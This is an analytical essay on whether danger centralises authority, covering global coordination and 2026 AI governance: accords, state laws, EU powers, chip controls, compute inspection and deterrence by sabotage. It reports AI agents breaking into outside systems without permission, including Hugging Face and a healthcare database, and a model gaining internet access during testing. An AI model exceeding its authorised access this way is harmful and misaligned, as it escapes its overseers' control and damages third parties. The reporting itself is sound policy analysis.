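Somin thinks the major powers can solve most global problems by agreement. A handful of them produce most greenhouse gases, and each is large enough to know that a deal would collapse without it. This approach works well for dangers like climate change, where a few small countries can stay out without doing much harm, but poorly for a germ that one person could make anywhere. Global control would therefore be most useful against such a germ, but it would also have to be most intrusive there.

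Some surveillance designs might reduce the danger of tyranny. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent bodies give permission, and that shows officials only the information they need. The permission requirement resembles the two keys, one British and one American, that officers needed to launch Thor missiles. Keeping the bodies independent would be harder under a world government, which might control all their appointments and budgets.

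### Three ways to escape competition

Destructive weapons are only one reason people give for wanting a world government. Assadi is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers then had to move, die or take up farming.

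He describes three conditions under which people could resist such pressure:

- **World government.** One authority with a monopoly on force bans practices that give an advantage but make life worse.
- **Strong coordination.** Separate states or groups agree not to use such practices, and keep the agreement without a ruler above them.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** Defence is so much easier than attack that a society can ignore its competitors and live as it likes.

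Assadi thinks it is difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three were absent. If that is right, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have failed. If each condition has a 70 per cent chance of failing, the probability of an evolutionary future is 34 per cent. For it to fall below 5 per cent, with the conditions equally likely, each would need about a 63 per cent chance of occurring. Assadi leaves the numbers to the reader and aims only to show that ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence. The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct first.

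Global control requires centralisation only if it takes the form of a world government. On a small scale, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated without it. In the 1970s they divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best spots. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. The international agreement to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals made national rules more alike without creating a world government.

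Technology might make such agreements easier to enforce. States could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or build machines together to check compliance. But technology can also help cheaters. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants were asked to write software that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament while secretly cheating. The winning program could confirm that an object was a warhead when it held very little nuclear material, so a state could have received credit for dismantling a weapon while keeping the real one.

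Societies with a defensive advantage can protect themselves without shared rules. For thousands of years the sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farming peoples, and they kept their way of life without making agreements with outsiders. If future technology favoured defence as strongly, societies could become more different from each other.

The three conditions work better against some of Bostrom's dangers than others. Strong borders would make a first strike less tempting, but they would not stop a resident from releasing a germ. Coordination could reduce that danger if every country supervised its own laboratories well, though one careless country might be enough to cause a disaster.

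The line between the first two conditions is also unclear. Assadi is unsure whether the American states were one state or several between 1781 and 1789, when they had a common congress but kept most of their powers. An agreement to control a dangerous technology could create the same uncertainty if its members let inspectors enter any laboratory and gave the inspectors their own police to back them up.

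## What has happened so far with artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a current test of the argument that danger centralises authority. It is an unusual test because governments began writing rules for AI before it had caused a catastrophe.

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). By September, Anthropic, a rival developer, had found four cases of its own models entering outside systems without permission (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent also hacked an Australian national healthcare database. By late October, OpenAI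 had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The known damage was limited, but in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its newest model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and for the first time rated a model's cyber risk as "Critical".

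Many Americans seem to want more protection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an exit poll at the November elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But people also object to data centres because of their electricity use, so the poll does not measure fear of AI alone. Some of the fear was also mistaken. When computer failures hit Microsoft, a large bank and the aviation regulator that month, the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that AI might be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK.

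### Who gained authority

| Measure | Level | Binding? | Who gained authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | National | No | Nobody |
| California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026 | State | Yes | State officials, mainly to receive reports and seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State | Yes | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
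| Illinois's law on AI in employment, in force since January 2026 | State | Yes | The state's human rights department |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI, since August 2026 | International | Yes | The European Commission |
| US–China dialogue, agreed in September 2026 | International | No | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | International | No | Nobody, since both only advise or discuss |
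| US controls on AI chips, extended in November 2026 | National, with effects abroad | Yes | The US Commerce Department |

Less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of the board in charge. They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the government cannot punish a company that breaks its promises. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed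 by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The companies also kept control over when to stop. OpenAI slowed its own work in August, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October after strengthening its defences. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in its internal systems in an earlier review. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

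State laws have more force. California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest must publish a safety plan, and all covered developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law sets similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state requires developers to get official approval before they release a model. The Illinois law bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment, so it is poor evidence for an argument about violence or catastrophe.

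These rules have converged without a common authority. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) shows that a failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, use the same threshold as California, 10^26 calculations.

The main attempts to centralise AI rules in Washington would have weakened them. A 2025 budget bill would have frozen state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Two months later the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill there, which then died. The administration and the technology companies want a single standard mainly because they think fifty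 sets of rules would slow the industry down, an economic reason that would apply even if AI were harmless.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, makes a security case for federal authority. At a debate in December, he said that states should keep control of matters such as fraud and children's online safety, while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act might divide the work roughly this way. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic co-author published an outline that would allow stricter state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so a version of this may pass in 2027, though Trump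 could veto it.

### Authority above the national level

The European Union has centralised the most. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, make the developer restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks. Companies outside the EU also have to comply if they offer their models there, which gives the rules some of the reach that Bradford calls the Brussels effect.

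The EU has postponed its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, but kept to the timetable for the rules closest to security. This is consistent with the security argument, but the EU had set the August date in 2024, long before the Hugging Face break-in, and it delayed the other rules mainly for economic reasons. The Commission had also proposed taking over the supervision of some AI systems from national regulators, which it presented as a simplification.

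The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their official statements are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims include preventing misunderstandings and sharing good ways to test advanced models.

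Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These promises are very different, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first but perhaps not the second.

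VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured minimal safeguards but had not defined them (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian account of the interview). The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person decided on it or merely pressed a button when a computer recommended it.

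The United Nations has gained even less. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI each year and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it, with the Dialogue's first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and governments limited both to non-military AI. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi has called for more international cooperation, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

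### When security keeps governments apart

A government that sees AI as dangerous may want common rules, but may also want to keep the technology from its rivals. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting computing power in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, estimates that rented computing power could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

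On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese customers more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. They also need licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though some American companies are exempt. The department said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A regulator in Washington thus decides whom a data centre in Malaysia may serve, although Malaysians have no vote there. As with access to dollars, one state gains authority over other countries because it controls something their companies need.

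American policy has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are allowed to buy because China is developing its own. If China succeeds, American controls will become much less effective, and any future inspectors will have to track two supply chains.

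Governments have also shifted their AI testing institutes towards national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, and its tasks now include assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems. The two institutes still work together, so a focus on security can bring allies closer while separating them from China.

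Security has also been a reason for governments to refuse joint declarations. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a statement that about 60 countries supported. The American vice-president warned there against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security. A year later, at a conference in Spain on military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments see the need for limits but do not want to restrain themselves more than their adversaries do.

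### Inspectors for computing power

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2023 putting the most powerful AI projects under an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear material. It would examine systems, limit how developers could use them, and require audits.

Inspectors would mainly watch computing power, because a large training run needs many thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm leaves few traces. The researcher Yonadav Shavit described in 2023 how this could work:

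1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that inspectors know where they are.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training.
3. Developers keep a detailed log of every large training run.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the records match the logs.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden project. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. But if those 10,000 were never registered, the chance is zero, however many registered chips he checks. Iraq defeated nuclear inspectors in much the same way before 1991. Registering the most advanced chips is feasible today because very few companies can make them, though it is less feasible for chips that buyers already own.

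Controlling AI poses two difficulties with no close nuclear equivalent. First, a thief can copy a finished model in hours, and guarding the chips that trained it does not undo the theft. Second, training needs less computing power as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller facilities.

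The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models internally, so checking released products would not be enough. Inspectors would have to see how companies use their unreleased systems, which are among their most valuable secrets. As in Iran, an agency could report a violation but would depend on its members to punish the violator. The system would probably fail if the United States or China closed its data centres to inspectors, since nobody could force either country to let them back in.

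### An agreement to slow down

Other people want developers to limit or delay the most advanced systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a more cautious pace. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in 2025. The treaty would cap the computing power used to train a model, require monitoring of all but small groups of chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

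A cap requires the same monitoring of chips as inspection does. An agreed pace requires more, because the parties also have to measure progress. If they limited only computing power, a company could keep advancing through better algorithms, but limiting the research would require someone to monitor what scientists were thinking about, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

Companies could make such an agreement among themselves, but competition law might forbid it, and they could not bind a foreign rival. Governments would therefore have to enforce any lasting version. Whether they complied would depend on what they expected to gain by cheating. Suppose a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if someone does, and the chance of detection is d. Cheating pays when:

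(1 − d) × G > d × L

If G is 10 and L is 30, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a government believes that the first superintelligent system would let it dominate the world, G might be 1,000, and with L still at 30 the chance of detection would have to be at least 97 per cent. An agreement to delay by a few months is therefore easier to keep than one that requires a government to give up what it sees as a decisive advantage.

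After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this will agree to slow down only if it can slow its rival by at least as much. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without such an agreement, but they are little guide to whether several competitors would stop for years.

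### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other without a common authority. If one government seemed close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try to gain such dominance. The three call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a conflict would escalate.

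Intelligence agencies would do the monitoring, and each state would enforce the limit for itself. This is a form of balancing. It would not transfer authority to any body above the state, but it might give governments more control over their own AI companies, because secrets and data centres would need military protection.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Here a government would have to strike first, based on its judgement of how close a rival's research was to success. If each of two governments had a 2 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other was about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be 33 per cent. A government could also mistake an agent that escaped from a company's test for deliberate sabotage. OpenAI did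 not detect unusual activity until three days after Hugging Face had reported the break-in, a delay that might be too long in a crisis. A channel for reporting incidents, like the one Washington and Beijing have agreed on, would be valuable.

Deterrence would fail outright if a government could hide its project or spread it over many small sites, or if sabotage delayed it by only a few weeks. It would not help much if all the rivals took the same risk together. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA. Sabotage can also make inspection harder, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did.

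### Too early to see a trend

The order of events only partly supports the security argument. The accord and the US–China talks followed the July incidents, but California, New York and the EU had all passed their laws by the end of 2025, and the chip controls are older still. The incidents therefore cannot have prompted those laws, though legislators may have foreseen the danger, as Hamilton hoped New Yorkers would.

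The danger was most visible in the United States, where companies developed the models involved in the known break-ins, but the national government chose a voluntary accord. The strongest powers went to the European Commission, which already had the staff, the courts and the habit of regulating products for 27 countries. Existing institutions seem to have mattered at least as much as the size of the threat, though this is tentative because there are so few cases.

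The record is too short to show whether authority outlasts the danger that created it. The US–China channel is a few months old, and the Commission has had little time to use its new powers. No one has yet seen how governments would react to an AI disaster that killed thousands. It might produce the kind of authority that the July break-in did not, or it might lead each government to take over its own companies and trust foreign ones even less.

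Early evidence about nuclear weapons would have been a poor guide to how they were later regulated. The Baruch Plan stalled at the end of 1946, and governments did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 22 years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war. AI is developing too quickly for anyone to count on having that much time.
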